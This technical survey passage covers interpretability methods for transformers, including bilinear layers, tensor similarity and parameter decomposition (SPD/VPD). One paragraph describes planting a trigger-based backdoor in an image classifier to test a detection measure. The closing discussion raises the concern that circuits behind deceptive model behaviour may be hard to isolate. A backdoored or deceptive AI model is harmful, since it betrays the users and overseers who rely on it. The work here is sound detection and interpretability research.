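$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

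Everything else cancels if it is the same in both groups. The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the directions in which the queries and keys encode the property, and the rank of $\Delta C$ gives the number of dimensions involved.

Lee and colleagues first tested this on small attention heads, using data with two known hidden properties. The method found the right number of dimensions as long as the head's keys had room to represent both properties in separate directions. When there wasn't enough room, the head represented them in overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong.

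They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. In heads that pick items of a requested category from a list, each category, such as fruits or animals, took up one dimension. Swapping two tokens' components in the space of five such categories moved attention from one token to the other much more effectively than swapping random components did. The swap didn't move all of the attention, so the heads also use other properties.

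In a second task, the prompt listed which object was in which box, and the model had to name the box containing one of the objects. The heads combined the object's place in the order (2 or 3 dimensions) with its identity (9 or 10 dimensions). Swapping both components moved most of the attention to another box. Each attention score then splits into a part for order, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder.

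This split depends on the coordinates used for queries and keys, even though replacing queries $q$ by $Mq$ and keys $k$ by $M^{-\top}k$ does not affect the model. Lee and colleagues obtain the parts by projecting the query orthogonally onto each property's directions, and this replacement changes angles. Suppose $q = k = (1,1)$ and a property is encoded along $(1,0)$. The property accounts for 1 of the total score of 2. With the matrix $M$ from the earlier example, $q$ becomes $(2,1)$, $k$ becomes $(1,0)$, and the property's direction remains $(1,0)$. The property now accounts for the entire score, which is still 2. QK attributions avoid this problem because they use only the product $W_{QK}$.

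The method also finds only properties that someone has thought to look for. Lee and colleagues say a next step is to search for properties without human guidance.

### Writing the whole model as one linear operator

MLPs and layer normalisation can also be frozen. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, write an activation function $\varphi$ as

$$\varphi(z) = \frac{\varphi(z)}{z}\, z$$

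and record the fraction during the run. For the common ReLU activation, this records whether each neuron was on (1) or off (0). Together with recorded attention weights and divisors, it turns every layer into a matrix that acts on the vectors of all positions. The product of these matrices represents the whole transformer on that input. Apart from biases, the next-token score is then

$$s_c = \sum_{j} u_c^\top\, \mathcal{T}_{t,j}\, x_j$$

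where $x_j$ is the embedding at position $j$ and $\mathcal{T}_{t,j}$ is the block of the product that leads from position $j$ to the current position. This gives an exact position term for each input token in a model of any depth, with MLPs included.

Atad and colleagues tested a variant that uses the model's own output vector in place of a candidate's direction. They masked up to 30% of an input, starting with the positions ranked highest, and measured how far the final vector moved. The variant scored 0.82 on an image model and 0.158 on BERT, while eight ways of combining attention maps across layers scored less than 0.6 and less than 0.09. Results were less clear for models that predict the next token. The operator is also very large, with about 69 billion entries for 128 tokens and vectors of 2,048 entries. The experiments stopped at models with 1 billion parameters.

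The operator does not explain why the recorded numbers have the values they do, and those numbers also depend on the input. For example, a layer that turns $x$ into $x + x^3$ outputs 2 at $x = 1$, so the recorded operator is "multiply by 2". At $x = 1.1$ this operator gives 2.2, but the layer outputs 2.43. Extrapolating from the slope at $x = 1$ would have given 2.4. Atad and colleagues do prove a bound on the operator's error when the input changes, but the bound includes the entire change in the model's output, so a prediction that the output stays the same would also satisfy it.

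As with frozen patterns alone, the first A in the induction example would also get no credit.

### MLPs without an activation function

Other researchers change the model so that nothing needs to be frozen. Many current models use an MLP called SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear functions of its input entry by entry after passing one of them through an activation function. Without the activation, this becomes a bilinear MLP:

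$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = P\,\big((Wx) \odot (Vx)\big)$$

Its effect on any output direction is a sum of products of two input entries, which we can write as $x^\top Q\, x$ with a symmetric matrix $Q$. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, split this into eigenvectors $p_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (p_i \cdot x)^2$$

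The eigenvectors come from the weights alone, with no input data, and there are no cross terms between them.

For example, a neuron that computes $x_1 x_2$ has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, and the formula gives

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

If only one input is 1, the two parts cancel, and if both are 1, the result is 1, so the neuron detects when two things are present together. Pearce and colleagues found this structure in a small language model trained on children's stories. One feature favours words like "good" when the current token is a negation such as "not" and the model would otherwise favour words like "bad". Its two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66. The corresponding two eigenvectors alone produced activations that had a 0.76 correlation with the real ones when the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit as a good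 example, but in three language models, two eigenvectors also gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features.

Removing the activation function from the MLP layers raises the loss only slightly. In a six-layer model, SwiGLU needed 6% less data than the version without an activation to reach the same loss, but with equal training time the losses were almost identical (1.336 and 1.337). Pearce and colleagues also converted a trained model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing its activation function. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the activation.

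In deep models, the method needs a sparse autoencoder to supply meaningful output directions, so it still depends partly on data. The eigenvectors must also be orthogonal, but the model's own features may not be.

### Attention from two tables

Bilinear attention makes the same kind of change to attention. Each head has two sets of query and key matrices, and the attention weight is the product of two attention scores:

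$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \big(q_t \cdot k_i\big)\big(\tilde q_t \cdot \tilde k_i\big)\, v_i$$

With no denominator, an earlier position's term in a single layer equals the effect of removing that position, as in plain linear attention. Each term has degree 5 in the embeddings instead of 3, because it contains two queries, two keys and a value.

Multiplying two scores lets a head require two matches at once. If one table gives 3 for any name and the other gives 2 for an aunt's name and 0 otherwise, "Sally" gets a weight of 6 and "Tom" gets 0. In the softmax example, where the scores were added, "Tom" kept a weight of 0.12. But a position that matches neither condition, with scores of −3 and −2, would also get a weight of 6.

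Bilinear attention is also a form of linear attention, because

$$\big(q \cdot k\big)\big(\tilde q \cdot \tilde k\big) = \big(q \otimes \tilde q\big) \cdot \big(k \otimes \tilde k\big)$$

where $\otimes$ lists all products of an entry of one vector with an entry of the other. With 128-entry keys, the combined keys have 16,384 entries, and the state is 128 times as large as in plain linear attention. The number of entries limits the rank of the table of attention weights before masking, which is at most 128 for plain linear attention and 16,384 for bilinear attention. With softmax, the rank can be as high as the number of tokens in the text. Computing with the state takes less work than softmax attention only for texts longer than about 16,384 tokens.

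According to *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026), transformers with bilinear attention and bilinear MLP layers perform about as well as standard ones. One of the paper's senior authors had compared four language models with about 500 million parameters, trained on web text to the same loss. Replacing SwiGLU made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches than the standard one to reach that loss.

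That figure has several caveats. Bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters. The comparison assumed equal time per step, although softmax attention ran much faster because its code was optimised. The models also normalised their queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation. In smaller models the bilinear versions did much worse, perhaps because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention at that size. The researcher estimated that bilinear attention was somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax.

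### Comparing polynomial models by their weights

We can compare two polynomial models without choosing test inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define tensor similarity as the cosine of the angle between the models' complete sets of coefficients, after merging coefficients that multiply the same product of inputs. They weight the coefficients so that the similarity equals the average agreement between the models' outputs on random, normally distributed inputs. For the functions $x$ and $x^3$, it is $3/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.77$. The similarity is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. Computing it layer by layer avoids listing all the coefficients of a deep model.

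They tested it by planting a backdoor in a model that reads house numbers. During part of the training, they labeled any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The attack worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. The table shows how sharply each measure separated versions of the model from before the attack from those after it.

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
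| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Cosine between the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best, but it requires already knowing about the diamond. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge. In a two-layer language model with bilinear attention, it also separated stages of training that other measures did not clearly distinguish. However, it is better at detecting that a function has changed than at identifying which components are responsible. Random inputs also differ greatly from real text, so a large change in similarity may come from inputs the model would never receive.

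A model can still be hard to understand when its exact polynomial is known. The researcher who trained the 500-million-parameter models wrote in 2026 that it was still very hard to reverse-engineer how such models perform a language task, or even some toy tasks. At that point, the researcher could not interpret a bilinear transformer the size of GPT-2 Small.

### Replacing the softmax in trained models

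Another option is to convert the attention of an existing softmax model, but simply swapping the formula rarely works. Kim, in *When Does Polynomial Attention Concentrate?*, kept the attention scores of four small language models and replaced the exponential with a power of the score, while keeping a denominator. With a power, the relative weight of two positions depends on the ratio of their scores instead of the difference. For scores of 3 and 2, squaring gives the first position 2.25 times the weight of the second, close to softmax's 2.72. For scores of 13 and 12, softmax still gives 2.72, but squaring gives only 1.17. None of the 14 replacements Kim tried worked for every model, although with some of them, two of the models could still find a fact hidden in a long text with perfect accuracy.

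Further training helps considerably. *Flexformer* (2026) reports that replacing the softmax in RoBERTa, a BERT variant, with fixed approximations severely damaged its results even after fine-tuning. Linear attention with a learned feature map, first trained to imitate the original attention weights, recovered nearly all of the performance. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) uses a similar imitation step to convert softmax attention to linear attention, then uses the resulting weights to initialize a Mamba model.

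Tests that only score given texts can miss damage from conversion. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) describes a converted model with 7 billion parameters that scored within 0.2 points of the original on such tests but 20.8 points lower when it had to write its own answers. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of failure to errors in the state that build up as the model writes. They converted 27 of the 36 attention layers in two models to Gated DeltaNet, then trained the converted models on their own output, with the original model scoring every token.

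Both converted models matched the originals at retrieving facts from texts of up to 32K tokens, whereas the best earlier method kept 68% of its original model's accuracy. The converted models solved 92% and 93.8% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 96.4% and 97% for the originals. But most of the conversion training changed all the weights, and two models can give similar answers through different mechanisms. A converted model's position terms therefore explain its own predictions, and only further tests could show whether they also apply to the original.

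## Can better parameter groups be learned from the model?

Each QK and OV circuit belongs to one head, and a model's designers fix the number of heads before training. Training doesn't force each head to learn exactly one behaviour, so several heads may share a behaviour or a single head may contribute to more than one. Where this happens, whole heads are poor units of study, and we have to look for better groups in the trained weights.

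### Several functions in one head

We can write any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each reading one direction of the input and writing one direction of the output. In the singular value decomposition, the read directions are orthogonal to each other, and so are the write directions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied this decomposition to the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small. For each head they decomposed the QK and OV products, with the biases included, giving 64 directions for each QK product and 65 for each OV product.

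They then scaled each direction by a mask, a number between 0 and 1, and trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions on one task while keeping as few directions as possible. On the task with Alice and Bob, they masked out 91% of the directions, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. On a task about gendered pronouns, they masked out 97%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. The method worked less well on a third task, which requires a number greater than an earlier one. With 5% of the directions, the exact-match score was 33%, compared with 77% for the Alice and Bob task and 86% for the pronoun task.

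Head 9.6, one of the heads that output a name, had several directions with apparently separate functions. Its seventh direction responds positively to names (3.5 on average) and negatively to action words such as "went" (−4.4). Its 28th also responds to names, but often more strongly at the first mention. In one prompt, "Kevin" scored 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second. Its first direction responds to the first token of the text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to later ones. Ahmad and colleagues inferred these roles from examples, and they acknowledge having no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match the model's own subroutines.

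A small example shows how that assumption can fail. Suppose a matrix is the sum of two behaviours, one that reads and writes $(1,0)$ and one that reads and writes $(1,1)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular directions of the sum are about $(0.85, 0.53)$ and $(-0.53, 0.85)$, which match neither behaviour. Only the second behaviour produces output on the input $(0,1)$, and only the first does on $(1,-1)$, but both singular directions are active on both inputs. If the model mostly receives inputs like these, the two original matrices describe it better, although we cannot tell this from the weights alone. The singular value decomposition also gives at most as many directions as the rank of the matrix, while a model may fit more behaviours than that into one matrix.

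### One function in several heads

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for behaviours spread across attention heads. They trained networks with 100,000 features to imitate single attention layers of an 18-layer model. Each feature moves information with its own attention pattern, a weighted mixture of the patterns of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. More of its features also linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

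Behaviours also seem to spread across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the values of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on one layer each. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat all of this as preliminary.

The researchers' imitation networks reuse the heads' attention patterns, so the networks cannot explain why a head attends where it does. To explain this, the researchers tried to rebuild the patterns from rank-one features, each of which matches one query direction with one key direction. They could not find a version that was both accurate and sparse. However many features they allowed, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. They suspect that the rank-one form is too restrictive because it lets each query feature interact with only one key feature.

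### From whole components to rank-one subcomponents

Parameter decomposition tries to find the groups by splitting the weights and testing which parts the model needs on each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which writes the model's parameters as a sum of components, each with as many parameters as the model itself. On AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey, one of APD's developers, lists three aims: the components should add up to the original parameters, the model should use as few of them as possible on any input, and each should be simple. Without the third aim, a single component equal to the whole model would be a perfect solution.

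APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input, keeps the top few, and trains them to reproduce the model's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write that APD needs too much memory, requires choosing in advance how many components to keep, and relies on gradients that often estimate importance poorly. They propose SPD as a replacement.

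First, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_m \omega_m\, \rho_m^\top$$

Subcomponent $m$ reads from the direction $\rho_m$ and writes to the direction $\omega_m$. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, each subcomponent is described by 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. The directions need not be orthogonal, and the number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix.

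Next, a separate network predicts a causal importance $g_m$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. If $g_m$ is 0, we can remove all or part of the subcomponent without changing the output, and if it is 1, we can't remove any of it.

To test these predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$\mu_m = g_m + (1 - g_m)\,\xi_m$$

where $\xi_m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An important subcomponent keeps its full strength, while an unimportant one can end up anywhere between absent and intact. Training penalises any change this causes in the model's output. It also penalises the sum of the importance values (each raised to some power), because otherwise the network could simply call everything important.

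In the example with two behaviours, when the subcomponents are the original matrices, only one is important on each of the two inputs, and the other can take any mask. The singular directions are both important on both inputs, so their penalty is twice as large. Training therefore favours the original matrices.

The random strengths guard against false explanations. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to a score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together could miss them. Random masks often weaken one more than the other, which changes the score. Random masks also rule out a decomposition that has a separate component for every training text and stores the right output in it. This works only if the components for all other texts are switched off, and random masks leave them partly on.

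### Adding an adversary

SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, but random masks were not enough for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that some rare combinations of masks on supposedly unimportant subcomponents made the output worse than random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced VPD, an adversarial method that uses gradient ascent to search for the values of $\xi_m$ that damage the output most. VPD trains the subcomponents to withstand both these values and random ones.

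The adversary has to apply the same mask values to every text in a batch. A model may contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise, and this noise normally cancels. If the adversary could choose new masks for each text, it could keep only the noise that pushes the output one way, and so defeat even a good decomposition.

VPD also adds a penalty on frequency, because two unrelated behaviours can share one subcomponent. One behaviour may use it when the input points along $\rho_m$ and the other when it points the opposite way. The penalty on importance gives no reason to separate them. The new penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important at $n$ positions is proportional to

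$$n \log_2(1 + n)$$

If each behaviour occurs at 500 of 1,000 positions, the penalty for the shared subcomponent is $1000 \log_2 1001 \approx 9{,}967$. The total penalty for two separate ones is $2 \cdot 500 \log_2 501 \approx 8{,}969$, or 10% less. Bushnaq and colleagues found this formula mostly by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best choice.

In VPD, the remainder is whatever the subcomponents leave out of a matrix, so the subcomponents and remainder add up exactly to that matrix. The method treats the remainder as unimportant on every input and trains it to be small.

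The network that predicts importance is much larger than the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Based on the sizes they list, its eight transformer layers have about 400 million weights, compared with the language model's 67 million parameters. It also processes the text in both directions, so the importance it predicts at one position can depend on later tokens.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs

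Once we have subcomponents for the query and key matrices, we can split the attention score between them. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so a query subcomponent has one read direction $\rho^Q_m$ for the whole layer. Its write direction consists of one block $\omega^{Q,h}_m$ for each head $h$. The same holds for the keys. If we substitute both sums into $x_t^\top W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h\, x_i$ and multiply out, we get

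$$q_t^h \cdot k_i^h = \sum_{m,n} \big(\rho^Q_m \cdot x_t\big)\,\big(\omega^{Q,h}_m \cdot \omega^{K,h}_n\big)\,\big(\rho^K_n \cdot x_i\big)$$

plus terms for the remainders. The first factor is how strongly the current position activates the query subcomponent, and the last is how strongly the earlier position activates the key subcomponent. The factor in the middle comes from the weights alone and differs between heads. This resembles the expansion into pairs of autoencoder features, but here the parts are pieces of the model's own weights.

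An example layer has two heads, A and B, and two pairs of subcomponents. One pair is active on every token, and the other matches "is" with an earlier "it". The first pair has activations of 1 and 1, and its middle factors are 2 in head A and 1 in head B. The second pair has activations of 2 and 3, and its middle factors are 1 in head A and 0.5 in head B. All other middle factors are zero.

| Pair | Head A | Head B |
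|---|---|---|
| General query with general key | 2 | 1 |
| "is" query with "it" key | 6 | 3 |
| Attention score | 8 | 4 |

If the current token is not "is", the second row drops to zero in both heads. The pair is therefore a parameter group that captures one behaviour in two heads, and each head also contains part of the other behaviour.

With rotary position embeddings, the middle factor also depends on the distance $\tau = t - i$ between the two positions:

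$$\omega^{Q,h}_m \cdot R_\tau\, \omega^{K,h}_n$$

where $R_\tau$ is the rotation for that distance. Suppose the keys have two entries and rotate by 60 degrees per position. If the query subcomponent writes $(1,0)$ and the key subcomponent writes a unit vector 60 degrees behind it, the factor is 0.5 at distance 0, 1 at distance 1, 0.5 at distance 2 and −0.5 at distance 3. This pair favours the previous token. Real heads combine many rotations at different speeds, so the pattern need not repeat every six positions.

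The middle factor alone has no fixed sign or size, because reversing both $\omega_m$ and $\rho_m$, or doubling one and halving the other, leaves the subcomponent unchanged. To compare pairs without reference to a particular text, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply the factor by the lengths of the two read directions and by the sign that each subcomponent's activation usually has where that subcomponent is important.

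### The same split in linear attention

Nothing in this derivation uses a softmax. In plain linear attention we can take it further, because the attention score is also the attention weight. Splitting the value and output matrices in the same way gives the value effect as

$$u_c \cdot W_O^h v_i^h = \sum_{j,l} \big(u_c \cdot \omega^O_j\big)\,\big(\rho^{O,h}_j \cdot \omega^{V,h}_l\big)\,\big(\rho^V_l \cdot x_i\big)$$

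again plus remainders. The product of the two sums splits each position term into contributions from sets of four subcomponents, one from each matrix.

The full product matters because the same match can have different effects in different heads. If the value effect in the example is 0.5 in head A and −1 in head B, the "it is" pair adds 3 to the candidate's score through head A and subtracts 3 through head B.

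For delta-rule layers, the same algebra would split the key-key products into pairs of key subcomponents. The activation functions, length normalisation and convolutions there would add recorded factors that depend on the text. Nobody seems to have tried any of this. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed uses softmax attention, and the earlier applications they mention were to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

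### A language model in about 10,000 subcomponents

The decomposed model has four layers with six heads each. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not its embeddings, into subcomponents. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these, about 2%, were important at any one position.

The next table compares losses, where lower is better. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

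| Version | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainders | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

These small differences in loss correspond to a lot of training, because a model improves slowly late in training. The important subcomponents alone perform like a model that has completed about a tenth of its training, so this description misses much of what the model learned in the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder gave an equivalent share of 10%.

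The adversary does far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With this vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the adversary has made the model worse than uniform guessing by changing only subcomponents that the method rates as unimportant. Training used only three such steps per batch, though it carried the adversary's masks over from one batch to the next.

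Other tests went better. Sparse dictionaries tend to split a general feature into many narrow ones as they grow. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted with a different threshold from the one that gave 9,972). Transcoders used more features almost in proportion to their size. The researchers also asked a language model to pick out the text that did not belong among a subcomponent's examples. When they ignored importance values below 0.1, the model did about as well as it did with transcoder features.

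VPD also reconstructed the model's output better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But VPD trains on the output of the whole model, while transcoders usually train on one layer at a time. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the methods on the same objectives. VPD still did better when they tested each method on an objective it hadn't trained on.

### Three behaviours in one attention layer

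Bushnaq and colleagues looked most closely at the second attention layer. It has 15 query subcomponents in use and 48 key subcomponents, so each head has 720 possible pairs. Every one of these subcomponents has weight in more than one head, and most have some weight in all of them.

The largest query subcomponent, q:316, and the largest key subcomponent, k:329, are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. In several heads, their middle factor is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. One of these heads gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token and would usually count as the layer's previous-token head. But removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Subtracting only the contribution of the q:316 and k:329 pair from the attention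 scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens.

The heads that share this pair seem to read largely different parts of the residual stream, so together they may move more information than one head could. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak, because most of the overlaps were close to those of random matrices.

The same query subcomponent, q:316, also forms a pair with k:119, which is important at 16% of positions, mainly punctuation, brackets, line breaks and common words such as "the" and "and". The pair draws attention to the most recent boundary, at a range that varies by head. One head attends many tokens back, two attend only a few tokens back, and the supposed previous-token head attends to a boundary token mostly when that token is the current one. Information about the most recent boundary could help the model close a bracket or continue a list. Removing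 q:316 disrupts both behaviours because it takes part in both, so they can be separated only at the level of pairs.

Another query subcomponent, q:308, responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It pairs with k:218, which responds to "it", and with k:485, which responds most to "there" and also to "here" and "it". If the earlier text contains none of these words, the product is small and q:308 has little effect, even when it is strongly active. So it is usually unimportant in "she is" and important in "there is". The detection is crude, so "is" sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The interaction occurs mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in a second.

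These case studies stop at one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues have not studied how subcomponents combine across attention layers, as in virtual heads.

### Explanations that are too small

To follow a prediction through the whole model, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that make the model predict "her" after "The princess lost". They trained new importance values for this one prediction, once with the adversary and once with all unimportant subcomponents removed.

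Simple removal left six subcomponents. Four carry gender information from "princess" to "lost", and two detect the verb and raise the scores of pronouns. With these six alone, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than the original model's 0.586. But an adversary that changed the other subcomponents could lower it to less than 0.0005. The version trained with the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" under attack was 0.443.

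The six are therefore enough to produce the answer, but the model also uses other subcomponents that support competing answers or suppress them. For the matching sentence about a prince, simple removal again left six subcomponents. With only those six, the model predicted "his" for the princess sentence. The researchers suggest that "his" is the default unless something contradicts it.

A second case shows the same problem in reverse. The model closes the bracket in "< u , v" with probability 0.547. If we remove the important output subcomponents of the second attention layer at the last position, the probability falls to 0.015. In the version without an adversary, the same removal leaves the probability near 1, which would suggest that the layer does not matter.

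Bushnaq and colleagues expect this problem in most methods that find subnetworks by masking without an adversary. Ahmad and colleagues use such a method, although in OV products and MLPs they fill the masked directions with activations from an altered prompt instead of zeros. Their results show that a small share of directions is nearly enough to perform a task, but the intact model may rely on many more.

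### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent has a single clear function, changing its write direction should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons, aiming to make the model complete all of them as surprised faces, such as ":o", without changing its predictions after colons in ordinary text.

They chose a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that is active almost only on the first character of an emoticon. Write $\omega$ and $\rho$ for its directions and $\hat u$ for the unembedding direction of "o", scaled to length 1. The edited matrix is

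$$W' = W - \omega\rho^\top - \alpha\,\hat u\,\rho^\top$$

The second term removes the old subcomponent, and the third adds its replacement with strength $\alpha$. The third term has a minus sign because this subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons, so the two signs cancel and the score of "o" rises.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, small low-rank changes to a matrix, to do the same job on the same matrix. With 10 training examples, the adapters disturbed text near emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, they disturbed both kinds of text less than the hand edit did. The hand edit needs no such training, but the researchers say they chose this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

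Some of the side effects may come from the fourth layer, which processes the edited output before the model computes its next-token scores. In a model with one linear-attention layer and no normalisation, every next-token score is linear in an output subcomponent's write direction, so we could calculate the effects of a similar edit to that subcomponent in advance.

### What the method may miss

Bushnaq and colleagues list the weakness against long adversarial searches as a main limitation, and they do not know how much resistance a decomposition needs. They suggest that it should withstand the combinations of removals that someone would realistically try when studying or editing a model. Their graphs of single predictions use gradients to measure how strongly one subcomponent affects another. When a softmax gives nearly all its weight to one position, small changes have almost no effect,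 so gradients can understate the effect of removing a subcomponent. Plain linear attention does not saturate this way.

Another problem is how to join subcomponents into larger groups. guydar, in *Brain dump on parameter decompositions*, calls SPD's layer-by-layer search a compromise, because the goal was to find mechanisms of the whole network. VPD clusters subcomponents, but only by comparing their importance at the same position. In an induction head, the query acts at the current token and the key at an earlier one, so this method may never group the query and key subcomponents. The pair formula connects a query with a key across positions, but only within one layer.

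The Alignment Forum post for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for larger models that people care about. A commenter asked whether it depends on components that matter only on a small share of tokens, because they expected the most important circuits, such as those behind deceptive behaviour, to be active much more often. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers pointed out that the method had found the previous-token pair, which is important almost everywhere. But the researcher conceded that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position. Every subcomponent would then always be important, so the penalties would barely favour one way of dividing the weights over another.
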